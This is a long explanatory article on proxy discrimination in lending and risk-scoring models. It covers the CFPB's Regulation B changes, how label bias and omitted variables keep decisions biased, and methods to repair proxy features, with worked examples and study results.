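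The rule still covers some proxies. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* quotes the new official commentary, which prohibits neutral criteria that work as proxies if a lender "designed or applied" them intending to favour or harm a protected group. The strength of the link therefore no longer decides whether a lender complies. A lender might comply if it chose a near-perfect proxy only because it predicts repayment, but would break the rule if it chose a much weaker one to keep a group out.

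An independence test can't measure intention, but its results could become evidence. A lender that learned a feature identifies a group, and kept it without a good reason, might struggle to explain why. This gives lenders some reason not to test, and one lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal requirement could itself create legal risk. Their interviewees also said that examinations by regulators, more than private lawsuits, had driven most of the testing, so the change in supervision may reduce testing even where the law still applies.

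Lenders can still run such tests. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the CFPB has signalled that creditors may perform "proxy analysis" and monitor outcomes by group for their own compliance. In lending, however, "proxy analysis" often means estimating customers' race, so this does not clearly permit lenders to screen features against those estimates.

According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a legal blog, the rule does not affect disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, or under state law. The rule's interpretation of the credit law is also disputed. The CFPB stresses that the Supreme Court has never decided whether that law allows disparate impact claims, while Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that it does.

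In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois, responded to the wider federal retreat with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. The guidance says that civil rights laws still prohibit unjustified disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination, and that federal agencies cannot rewrite those laws. It explains existing law and creates no new duties, so it does not give lenders a cut-off for proxies.

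A lender in one of these states may have to justify decisions that disproportionately harm one group, even if nobody intended the harm and every feature passed a proxy test with income held fixed. The conditioning set could help justify them if the lender can show why each variable in it is a legitimate reason for a difference between groups.

National lenders also have a practical reason to keep testing. According to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, many of them will probably keep their compliance programmes, because claims under the federal credit law have a five-year time limit and a future administration could revive reviews of past lending. A lender that expects such a review should keep its test results, the cut-off it used and its reasons for choosing it.

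## When do decisions stay biased after the proxies are gone?

Suppose a lender's tests make no errors, so the other features it keeps reveal nothing about the protected attribute, singly or together, beyond what the admissible variables reveal. The lender's model still learns from past outcomes and uses the admissible variables, and both can carry bias into its decisions.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

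Many US health systems use risk scores to choose patients for extra care. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such score in a paper reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The score predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the extra care. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

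The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest barriers to treatment and lower trust in doctors as possible reasons. The cost figures were correct but understated how much care Black patients needed, which is a form of label bias.

Removing proxies could have made this worse. Black patients accounted for about 12% of the records and 17.7% of the patients the score selected automatically. If the features had been jointly independent of race, the score would have selected the same percentage of each group, and the Black share of those selected would have fallen to about 12%. When the researchers simulated a selection based on equal illness, the Black share rose to 46.5%. A test that held nothing fixed would also have discarded useful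 diagnoses, such as high blood pressure, which 44% of Black patients and 29% of white patients had.

The more direct remedy is to choose a better outcome to predict. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the score's manufacturer confirmed the problem in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which removed most of the bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as outcomes, and reports that data on only 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased one.

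### An experiment with false labels

When no better outcome is available, removing proxies can limit the effect of label bias. Ceccon and colleagues tested this by changing favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones in the training data for some members of the disadvantaged group, for example by recording some women who earned more than $50,000 as earning less. They left the test data unchanged so they could check how often the model recognised people whose true outcome was favourable.

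On Adult, this rate was initially 8 percentage points higher for men than for women. The gap grew to 21 points when the researchers changed a fifth of women's favourable labels, and to 55 points when they changed all of them. The table gives each group's rates before and after the researchers changed all the disadvantaged group's favourable labels. All the models are logistic regressions, and the AUC measures how well the other features predict the protected attribute.

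| Dataset and protected attribute | AUC for S | Advantaged group: before → after | Disadvantaged group: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 65% → 65% | 29% → 2% |
| Crime, race | 0.98 | 90% → 85% | 57% → 18% |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 61% → 60% | 53% → 5% |
| German Credit, age | 0.79 | 89% → 79% | 82% → 54% |
| Compas, race | 0.69 | 85% → 22% | 68% → 7% |
| Folktables, race | 0.68 | 83% → 75% | 79% → 66% |

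When the features predict the protected attribute well, the false labels hurt the disadvantaged group and have almost no effect on the advantaged group. On Compas and on Folktables, a set of US census records used to predict employment, the gap between the groups did not change significantly.

Datasets differ in many ways besides their proxies, so Ceccon and colleagues also varied the proxies within a dataset. They removed features one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with the protected attribute, until a classifier could predict the attribute no better than chance. With fewer proxies left, the false labels widened the gap less. This effect appeared on both Adult and Folktables but was larger on Adult, which started with stronger proxies.

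This is good evidence for removing proxies, because the people and the false labels stayed the same and only the features changed. In another test, which left all labels unchanged, removing only the feature most correlated with marital status made the Adult model much fairer, but the equivalent step on Folktables had almost no effect.

A narrower gap can also mean that the advantaged group is doing worse. On Compas, the favourable outcome is not reoffending. After the researchers changed the labels, the gap fell slightly, from 17 points to 15, but only because the model now predicted that nearly everyone would reoffend. If the rate of favourable predictions for white defendants had stayed at 85%, the gap would have been 78 points.

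This is partly due to the size of the disadvantaged group. On Compas, changing all of the group's favourable labels cuts the share of people recorded as not reoffending from about 56% to 37%. A model with the usual 50% cut-off will then predict that most people reoffend. On Folktables, the disadvantaged group is only 11% of the data, so far fewer labels are false.

Ceccon and colleagues report the gap but not each group's rate for the runs in which they removed features, so their results don't show how much of the improvement on Adult came from better predictions for women and how much from worse predictions for men.

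### How an admissible variable absorbs the effect of S

A simple linear model suggests an answer, and also shows how bias can enter through an admissible variable. Suppose a company pays members of one group (S = 1) $10,000 less than equally qualified colleagues. A developer trains a model to predict pay (Y) from a qualification score (A), which is admissible. In thousands of dollars, the true relationship is:

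Y = b₀ + b₁A + βS + error, with β = −10

The developer leaves out S and fits a straight line to A alone. The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of A and Y divided by the variance of A. Substituting the true relationship for Y gives:

slope = Cov(A, Y) / Var(A) = b₁ + β × Cov(A, S) / Var(A)

The second term is the error from leaving out S, the same shift that the coefficient-shift test measures. Suppose each group is half of the staff, the score has a variance of 1 within each group, and the underpaid group scores 0.5 higher on average. Then:

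Cov(A, S) = 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125

Var(A) = 1 + 0.25 × 0.5² = 1.0625

change in slope = −10 × 0.125 / 1.0625 ≈ −1.18

The model therefore undervalues each point of qualification by about $1,180, which hurts the underpaid group more because its members have higher scores. If they scored 0.5 lower than the other group instead, the model would overvalue each point by about $1,180, which would still disadvantage the underpaid group because the other group would have the higher scores.

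This is omitted-variable bias, with the protected attribute as the omitted variable. In *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms*, Lum and Johndrow (2016) cite it as a reason that leaving out the attribute doesn't prevent discrimination. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) calls the result *latent discrimination*. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) derives the same kind of shift for education, ethnicity and salary, and recommends including the attribute while fitting the model and removing its component afterwards.

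SeqSel does not prevent this shift, because it never tests the admissible variables. The model is still causally fair, since changing someone's group while keeping their qualifications the same would not change the prediction. Something similar may have happened in SeqSel's Compas experiment, where the admissible variables correlated with race.

Comparing weights with and without S can mislead in ridge regression, and it is even less reliable in lasso. Tschantz points out that lasso, which sets some weights to exactly zero, may keep either of two overlapping features and drop the other.

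### Who bears the cost of a false label

In the pay example, the change in slope creates a gap of only about $600 between the groups' average predictions (1.18 × 0.5, in thousands). Most of the $10,000 penalty affects everyone equally, because the model still has to match the company's average pay, which the penalty lowers by $5,000.

The split depends on how well the features predict group membership. Let R² be the share of the variation in S that a linear regression on the model's features explains. The gap caused by the penalty is then R² times the penalty:

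| R² for S | Underpaid group: prediction too low by | Other group: prediction too low by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| 0.06 (the example) | $5,300 | $4,700 | $600 |
| 0.5 | $7,500 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| 1 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

This matches Ceccon and colleagues' results, in which false labels harm only the group they describe when proxies are strong but harm everyone when proxies are weak. Removing proxies lowers R², which narrows the gap partly by improving predictions for the underpaid group and partly by worsening them for the other group. When the groups are the same size, each change accounts for half of the narrowing.

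Whether removing proxies is an improvement depends on how the company uses the predictions. If it promotes the 50 people with the highest predictions, an error that is the same for everyone has no effect on who is promoted, so removing proxies helps the underpaid group. If it promotes everyone whose prediction is above a fixed figure, people in both groups miss out on promotion because of the shared error. The Compas models used a fixed cut-off, which is why the false labels hurt white defendants too.

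### When dropping a feature improves predictions

Removing a feature can also make predictions of the true outcome more accurate. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give the example of courts that want to predict crime but have only arrest records. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But heavy policing also makes a future arrest more likely. If neighbourhood has little effect on crime, a model that uses it to predict arrests will raise this person's predicted risk when it should lower it.

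Their theorem covers any model trained on a recorded outcome R in place of the true outcome Y. Let W be the feature in question and X the other features. Adding W changes the mean squared error in predicting Y by:

V − 2C

V = E[Var(R | X)] − E[Var(R | X, W)]

C = E[Cov(prediction using X and W, Y | X)]

V measures how much W makes the predictions vary among people with the same X, and C measures how much that variation follows the true outcome. Dropping W improves accuracy if C is less than half of V. In the policing example, C is negative, so dropping neighbourhood is certain to improve accuracy. If R differs from Y only by random noise, C equals V, so adding W cannot reduce accuracy.

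Nobody can calculate C without knowing the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this by simulating future crimes for 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a US county. Leaving out neighbourhood improved predictions when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others with the same age and record. Including it was better when they assumed instead that those people were sufficiently more likely to offend.

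They also used the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, synthetic records designed to resemble the real ones. One model predicted future costs from 150 features covering health, past costs and demographics. A smaller one used only 128 features describing current health. Both were trained to predict costs, but for any number of places in the programme, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

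This supports removing features, but not necessarily the ones an independence test would remove. An unconditional test would remove many of the diagnoses that the better model relied on. If the test instead conditioned on the diagnoses as admissible variables, it would probably remove past costs, because Black patients had lower costs at the same level of health, and the resulting model would be close to the better one.

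### When a feature means different things in different groups

The outcomes may be correct and the features unrelated to group, and a model can still be wrong about both groups. Suppose 30% of group A and 30% of group B changed jobs in the past year, so that changing jobs is independent of group. In group A, most of these people were laid off, while in group B most moved to a better job. The groups are the same size:

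| | Group A: default rate | Group B: default rate | Prediction without S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed jobs | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Did not change jobs | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A model is *calibrated* for a group if, for example, 20% of the members with a predicted risk of 20% default. Here the model underestimates the risk of job changers in group A and overestimates the risk of those in group B. Testing whether job changes are independent of group cannot reveal this, because the test compares how common job changes are in each group, not how they relate to repayment.

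*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited 79,251 three-year personal loans from a US online lending platform and found miscalibration. The platform approved and priced loans automatically, without using race or gender. The researchers reasoned that if it priced risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3%, and loans to women earned 9.1%. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men therefore got cheaper loans than others.

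The platform did not intend these gaps, since its target returns for Black borrowers and men were among the highest. The gaps remained when the researchers simulated every approved applicant taking the loan they first asked for, which suggests that better shopping around by Black borrowers and men does not fully explain them.

The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same features. Their model underestimated the risk of default for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. The platform's score probably erred in the same way, because among people paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

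Adding race and gender to the model corrected the miscalibration. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem, because the AUC for predicting default rose only from 0.665 to 0.667. The researchers estimate that the corrected model would have these effects:

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | −3 points | +0.8 points |
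| Other racial and ethnic groups | +1 point | Little change |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | Little change |

Correcting the model would therefore help women but make loans more expensive and harder to get for Black borrowers. It would also be disparate treatment, which is illegal. A lender could instead look for features that explain the remaining differences. Coots and colleagues suggest that groups may differ in how much help they can get from family and friends in a crisis, but they doubt a lender could easily identify and collect the right information.

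The audit may understate the gaps because the platform estimated race and gender from names and other data. Its comparison of returns covers pricing but not approvals. The study also didn't test the features for independence, so it shows what can go wrong when a model leaves out race and gender, but not how SeqSel would have performed.

Removing more proxies would probably make this kind of miscalibration worse. As in the pay example, removing them spreads the difference between the groups over everyone. This helps the disadvantaged group when the difference comes from false labels, but here the difference in risk is real, so the predictions become too high for one group and too low for the other. Independence tests cannot distinguish these two cases. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data that reflect real differences between groups.

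### Admissible variables that carry past discrimination

Even a real difference in the records may result from earlier discrimination. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus make this point about parole decisions in a 2020 article. A parole board might remove ethnicity from its data but keep the number of previous offences, which can reflect racial bias in policing and plea bargaining.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom have broken the law. Police catch half of the offenders in group B but a quarter of those in group A, so 100 people in group B and 50 in group A have a conviction. If an employer treats convictions as admissible and rejects everyone who has one, it rejects 10% of group B and 5% of group A, although both groups broke the law equally often. As with promotions at Duke Power, the decisions pass the test because they are independent of group given the admissible variable.

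A clean record is also weaker evidence in group A that someone has not broken the law. About 16% of the people without a conviction in group A have broken it (150 of 950), compared with 11% in group B (100 of 900). Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research that found a difference of this kind in Seattle, where police concentrated on certain areas and so arrested Black people who delivered drugs at higher rates than white people who did the same.

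Past discrimination can also affect repayment. Kusner and Loftus note that if employers are less willing to hire disabled people, a disabled borrower may find it harder to repay a loan. The record of a default would be accurate, so a lender could satisfy equal opportunity while its decisions repeated the employers' discrimination.

Kusner and Loftus recommend using a causal model to estimate how much of a record is due to discrimination. This requires assumptions about unrecorded causes, which the data cannot confirm. They also warn that when ethnicity influences nearly every variable in the graph, an algorithm may only hide the problems in a system that needs fundamental change.

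### Which fairness measures does proxy removal guarantee?

The table covers the case where the tests make no errors and the model uses only admissible variables and features that passed the tests. *Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and Loftus favour, requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group.

| Measure | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Yes, if all the model's features are jointly independent of S with nothing held fixed |
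| Conditional demographic parity | Yes, if the features are jointly independent of S given all the admissible variables |
| Causal fairness | Yes, under SeqSel's assumptions, including faithfulness |
| Counterfactual fairness | Yes under faithfulness if all the features are jointly independent of S, but not if the model uses admissible variables that S affects |
| Equal opportunity | No, unless the features are jointly independent of S given the true outcome |
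| Calibration within each group | No |

The job-change example shows that decisions can meet one guarantee and fail another. A lender that refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 15% refuses 30% of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. But of the people who would repay, it approves 75% in group A and only 70% in group B, because more of the job changers it refuses in group B would have repaid.

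If the groups have different default rates, demographic parity rules out calibration. In this example, 16% of group A and 10% of group B default. A calibrated model's predictions would have to average 16% for group A and 10% for group B, but predictions that are independent of group have the same average in both. A lender that removes every link between its predictions and the protected attribute therefore makes predictions that are wrong on average for at least one group.

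These guarantees apply to the model's output, but a person may make the final decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) analyses a decision-maker who receives a model's prediction but has mistaken beliefs about how groups differ. It argues that excluding close proxies can increase disparities in this situation, because the predictions may contain less information about the true differences. For example, a loan officer who wrongly believes that women often default would then have less evidence to correct that belief.

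## What does deleting a proxy cost, and can the feature be repaired instead?

A proxy often carries information about the outcome as well as the protected attribute, and deleting it loses both. Sharma measured the loss on Californian census records from 2018, using a classifier that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. Education had failed the distributional proxy test for one racial group, and removing it lowered the classifier's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. This means that if you pair a person who earns more than $50,000 with one who doesn't, the classifier ranks the wrong person higher 11.3% of the time instead of 10.4%, or about 9% more often.

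The loss was probably small because other columns, such as occupation and working hours, carry some of the same information as education. In Sharma's simulations, deleting a strongly predictive proxy lowered AUC by 0.042 to 0.051.

*Fairness-Aware Learning with Prejudice Free Representations* (2020) describes a procedure that removes features one by one. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, the procedure flagged working hours, among other features. Žliobaitė and colleagues consider working hours a good explanation for part of the pay gap. The paper argues that developers should equalise the groups' outcomes whatever the consequences, then recover accuracy by adding harmless features. This works only if such features exist and the developer can collect them.

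### Who bears the cost

An overall accuracy figure doesn't show who is worse off. Suppose 200 people with the same income apply to a lender that can make 60 loans. In group A, 70 of 100 applicants have a diploma, and in group B, 30 of 100 do. In both groups, 90% of people with a diploma would repay, and 70% of people without one. The table compares three rules, each of which chooses at random among people it treats alike:

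| Rule | Loans to group A | Loans to group B | Chance for someone in group B with a diploma | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among people with diplomas | 42 | 18 | 60% | 54 |
| Ignore diplomas | 30 | 30 | 30% | 48 |
| Approve everyone in group B with a diploma, then choose among the rest | 18 | 42 | 100% | 50 |

Deleting the diploma feature gives group B 12 more loans, but it halves the chance of a loan for members of the group who have a diploma, because the lender can no longer distinguish them from those who don't.

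Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that a rule like the third one always exists under two assumptions. People with the same features must be equally qualified whatever their group, and fewer members of the disadvantaged group must have the features of a highly qualified person. A simplified rule ignores some features and gives everyone who matches on the rest the same average score. For any such rule, another rule is at least as good however many places there are, and for some number of places it selects both better-qualified people and more of the disadvantaged group. They construct this rule by separately scoring disadvantaged people who are better qualified than their average score indicates, or advantaged people who are less qualified.

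This argument against deletion is weaker than it may sound. The third rule uses group membership, which lenders aren't usually allowed to do. The theorem also doesn't imply that restoring a deleted feature will help the disadvantaged group, and here group B would get 12 fewer loans if the feature were restored.

The second result matters more for proxies. When the lender knows who has a diploma, also knowing group membership doesn't improve its predictions of repayment. Once the lender deletes the diploma, group membership becomes useful for prediction, because group A's repayment rate is 84% and group B's is 76%. A learning algorithm will then put more weight on any remaining proxies, so deleting only the most obvious ones could make the others more influential. This cannot happen if the remaining features contain no information about group membership.

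Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a similar effect in "ban-the-box" policies, which stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after these policies took effect. One interpretation is that employers relied more on race when they could no longer see a record.

Zhang and Harman (2021), in *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness*, report that adding features improved fairness by 38% on average and also improved accuracy. Adding training data did not improve fairness, and could reduce it when there were too few features. Their result concerns larger feature sets in general, so it doesn't show that restoring a known proxy is safe. Galhotra and colleagues found the largest gap between groups in the model that used every feature, so which features a developer adds seems to matter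 more than how many.

### What deletion has in its favour

Deletion is easy to verify from the list of a model's inputs. A lender needs race data to run the tests beforehand, but it doesn't need to know an applicant's race to leave out a column.

Deletion may also hold up better when the population changes. In Galhotra and colleagues' simulation, SeqSel and GrpSel stayed fair when the effect of S on the outcome changed, but reweighting did not. Reweighting makes some training records count more than others to balance the groups. The weights are based on the relationship between group and outcome in the training data, so they correct by the wrong amount once that relationship changes. If a model doesn't use the features on a path from S, the strength of that path doesn't affect its predictions.

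The experiment changed the strength of existing arrows in the causal graph, and the guarantee holds only if the shift doesn't add new ones. Suppose car dealers started refusing credit to members of group B. Car ownership would become a proxy even among people with the same income, and a model that had kept it as a feature would become unfair even though the model itself hadn't changed. A developer should therefore rerun the tests from time to time. The repairs below also need rechecking, because they all rely on relationships estimated from past data.

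### Fitting the model with S and averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method that removes proxy effects and predicts better than a model without the contentious variables. The developer trains the model with S included, so that the other features don't stand in for it. To make a prediction, the developer ignores the person's own group and averages the model's outputs over the groups in the population.

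A well-fitted model that never sees S predicts:

Σ P(s | x) × E[Y | x, s]

Here E[Y | x, s] is the average outcome for people with features x in group s. The model in effect guesses each person's group from their features, through P(s | x). The averaged version uses the same weights for everyone:

Σ P(s) × E[Y | x, s]

In the coefficient-shift example, people in group A cost the insurer $100 more and address had no effect, but the model without S added about $10 for a flagged address. Half the customers belong to group A, so averaging over S instead adds $50 to everyone's price and nothing for the flag. Mathias Lindholm and colleagues developed this approach for insurance in 2022 and called it *discrimination-free pricing*.

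Averaging also removes the omitted-variable shift from the pay example. When the regression includes S, the coefficient on S captures the $10,000 penalty, and the estimated value of each qualification point is correct. After averaging, everyone's prediction is $5,000 too low, so the penalty creates no gap between the groups, no matter how closely qualifications correlate with group. Deleting proxies narrows the gap that appears when S is omitted, but only by discarding information.

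The method needs S in the training data and enough overlap between the groups. Almost no one listed as a "Husband" in Adult is female, so the model would have to extrapolate what a female husband would earn. Averaging also changes nothing when a feature is independent of group, because P(s | x) then equals P(s), so it would not correct the miscalibrated predictions for people who changed jobs.

Averaging also doesn't guarantee demographic parity. If flagged addresses did lead to more claims, flagged customers would still pay more, and more of them belong to group A. Huang and Hooker cite research showing that even when an insurer's cost model is fair, customers' responses and the insurer's price optimisation can make prices unfair.

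### Subtracting the part of a feature that S explains

Another option is to *residualise* the feature. The developer regresses X on S and subtracts the predicted difference. If some of the difference is admissible, the developer also includes A in the regression and subtracts only the part due to S. *Impartial Predictive Modeling* treats the general aim of making predictions impartial with respect to S as the correct statistical definition of the task.

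At the same income, members of group A are ten percentage points more likely to have the neighbourhood flag. Residualising subtracts 0.1 from the flag for everyone in group A, so 1 becomes 0.9 and 0 becomes −0.1. Both groups then average 0.5 in the high-income band and 0.3 in the low-income band. A linear model that uses the residualised flag and income would give both groups the same average prediction at each income.

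But only members of group A have the new values 0.9 or −0.1, so a decision tree could use the feature to separate the groups perfectly, even though it has no correlation with group at a given income. With amounts such as savings, the difference between groups is less obvious, but their spread can still differ after the averages match. Residualising is therefore reasonably safe only with linear models, and even then approval rates can differ, because they depend on more than averages.

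The repair also requires knowing each applicant's group at the time of the decision, because the amount to subtract depends on the group. Two applicants with flagged addresses and identical records would get different scores if they belonged to different groups.

### Sharma's feature adjuster

Sharma's method avoids this by estimating the correction from other features. A simple version would be to cap the length of a person's credit history, so that very long histories no longer reveal age but shorter ones still help predict repayment. The *feature adjuster* learns such changes automatically:

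1. The developer runs the distributional proxy test and sets aside a feature X that fails.
2. A second model, g, reads each person's other features (W) and returns a correction, giving the adjusted feature X + g(W).
3. Training changes g to minimise M² + λ × the average squared correction. M is a smooth approximation to the group's highest share in any region of the adjusted feature, and λ sets the penalty for large corrections.
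4. The developer trains the lending model on W and the adjusted feature.

A small correction usually moves nobody from one region to another, so without the smooth approximation the training algorithm would get no signal of whether it was improving. Sharma therefore counts each person partly towards nearby regions. The adjuster needs S only during training.

These are the results for education on the Californian census data, where the threshold for failing the test was 28%, with a neural network as the adjuster:

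| Version of education | Group's highest share in any region | Gain in AUC over deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 0.010 |
| Random noise added | 25.6% | 0.001 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24.0% | 0.009 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16.1% | 0.008 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14.0% | 0.005 |
| Deleted | 11.4% | 0 |

With λ at 0.05, the group's highest share fell close to its 11.7% share of the population, and the feature kept over three-quarters of its predictive value. In the simulations, every proxy passed the test after adjustment, and strongly predictive proxies kept 68% to 90% of their predictive value. Weakly predictive proxies kept 39% to 137%, a wide range mostly because they had little predictive value to begin with.

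However, the lending model receives W as well as the adjusted feature. Anyone who knows g can subtract g(W) to recover the original feature exactly, and a flexible model can learn to do roughly the same. The adjusted feature and W together therefore reveal as much about S as the original feature and W did. This may partly explain why accuracy holds up so well.

The adjuster also works only if W contains information about group, which it uses to determine whose values to change. So Sharma included two columns in the simulations that together revealed group.

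### Redrawing the bins

Data publishers often replace exact numbers with ranges, or *bins*, such as income brackets. If each bin contains the same mix of groups, knowing a person's bin reveals nothing about their group. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues, 2025) shows how to find such bins.

Their example has 16 people sorted by income, eight blue and eight red. Four bins of equal size would put three red people and one blue person in the lowest bin. To find better boundaries, the algorithm goes up the list and calculates the share of blue people so far. This share equals the overall share of one half after the 6th, 8th, 12th and 14th person, so only these positions can be boundaries. The algorithm then picks the three that keep the bins closest in size. One solution has bins of six, two, four and four people, each half blue.

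The binned feature is exactly independent of group in the data used to draw the bins, and assigning a new person to a bin doesn't require S. However, exact solutions are often unavailable for the features that most need them. Each boundary must be an income below which the same percentage of each group falls. If one group earns more at every level, no such income exists, and any boundary the algorithm finds in a sample is there by chance.

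In experiments on simulated data with two groups whose averages differed by one standard deviation, only one dataset in 30 had an unbiased solution with three bins. With more than two groups, almost none did. On German Credit, about a third of cases had no unbiased solution, and that share rose to nearly 60% with more bins. Asudeh and colleagues therefore also allow a small imbalance. With a limit of 3%, every case had a solution, usually with bins of nearly equal size.

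They also binned age, loan amount and loan duration in the German Credit data and trained a logistic regression to predict risky loans. Halving the initial imbalance between men and women reduced the gap in favourable predictions from 5.5 percentage points to 0.5. Accuracy rose from 67% to 70%, but the F1 score, which measures how well the model picks out risky loans, fell from 0.25 to 0.18.

The improvement may be mostly an artefact of approving nearly everyone. The reported gaps and ratios imply that favourable predictions rose from about 88% to 94% for men and from 82% to 94% for women. In this dataset, 700 of the 1,000 borrowers are good risks, so a model that approved everyone would also be about 70% accurate, with no gap between men and women. Asudeh and colleagues stress that unbiased bins do not guarantee fair predictions.

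### Choosing features by their effect on decisions

A developer can also measure how much a feature changes the model's disparity, instead of measuring the feature's link with S. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (Little, Navarro and colleagues, 2026) defines two scores for this. For the *occlusion* score, the developer trains the model with and without the feature and compares the disparity, as in drop-one analysis. For the *permutation* score, the developer shuffles the feature's values among people before retraining, which breaks the feature's links with all other variables.

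Retraining for every feature is slow, so Little and colleagues train 2,000 small models, each on a random 20% of the records and 20% of the features. They compare the average disparity of the models that lack a given feature with the average for all the models. This should also help with duplicated features, because if postcode is missing from a small model, the sales-district code is usually missing too. But the comparison only measures a feature's effect in the small models, and the full model may use its features differently.

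On Adult, "Husband" did the most harm to fairness between the sexes. Working hours also harmed it but were important for accuracy, so deleting them would make predictions worse. On German Credit, loan duration and amount improved accuracy without harming fairness.

Belitz, Jiang and Bosch, in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, combine the two considerations by choosing the features that maximise:

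AUC − weight × unfairness

The developer chooses the weight and the measure of unfairness.

Selecting features by their effect can give a different result from an independence test. Job changes were unrelated to group in the earlier example, so an independence test would keep them, even though using them led the lender to approve a smaller share of the people who would repay in group B than in group A. Without that feature, the model would predict a 13% risk for everyone, which is below the lender's 15% cut-off, so the lender would approve every applicant. This closes the gap, but the model no longer distinguishes between applicants, so a developer should look at accuracy and each group's rates alongside the score. The results also apply only to the model, data and fairness measure used, and someone who tries many sets of features will probably find one with a small gap by chance.

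### Where the law may rule out these methods

All these methods use the protected attribute at some stage:

| Method | When it needs S | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Testing the features | The model can't use the feature |
| Averaging over S | Training the model | Features get no weight for standing in for S, if the model is accurate and the groups overlap |
| Residualising | Training and every decision | The feature has no linear link with S |
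| Feature adjuster | Training the adjuster | The feature is more likely to pass the chosen test |
| Unbiased bins | Drawing the bins | Every bin has the same mix of groups in the data used |
| Selection by effect | Comparing models | A smaller disparity on the chosen measure |

Residualising carries the clearest legal risk in American lending, because the lender would use an applicant's race or sex in the decision about that applicant. The other methods use S only before the decision. Sharma writes that it is not settled whether the law permits this, even though other established methods for reducing bias do the same. Many lenders keep race and sex data away from their modellers. To use averaging or the adjuster, they would have to change that policy or have a separate team do the training.

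Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), suggest that lawmakers could instead, among other options, require firms to collect data on protected groups or to use statistical models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables, as averaging over S tries to do. Under such a rule, a firm that trained its model without S might have to explain why.
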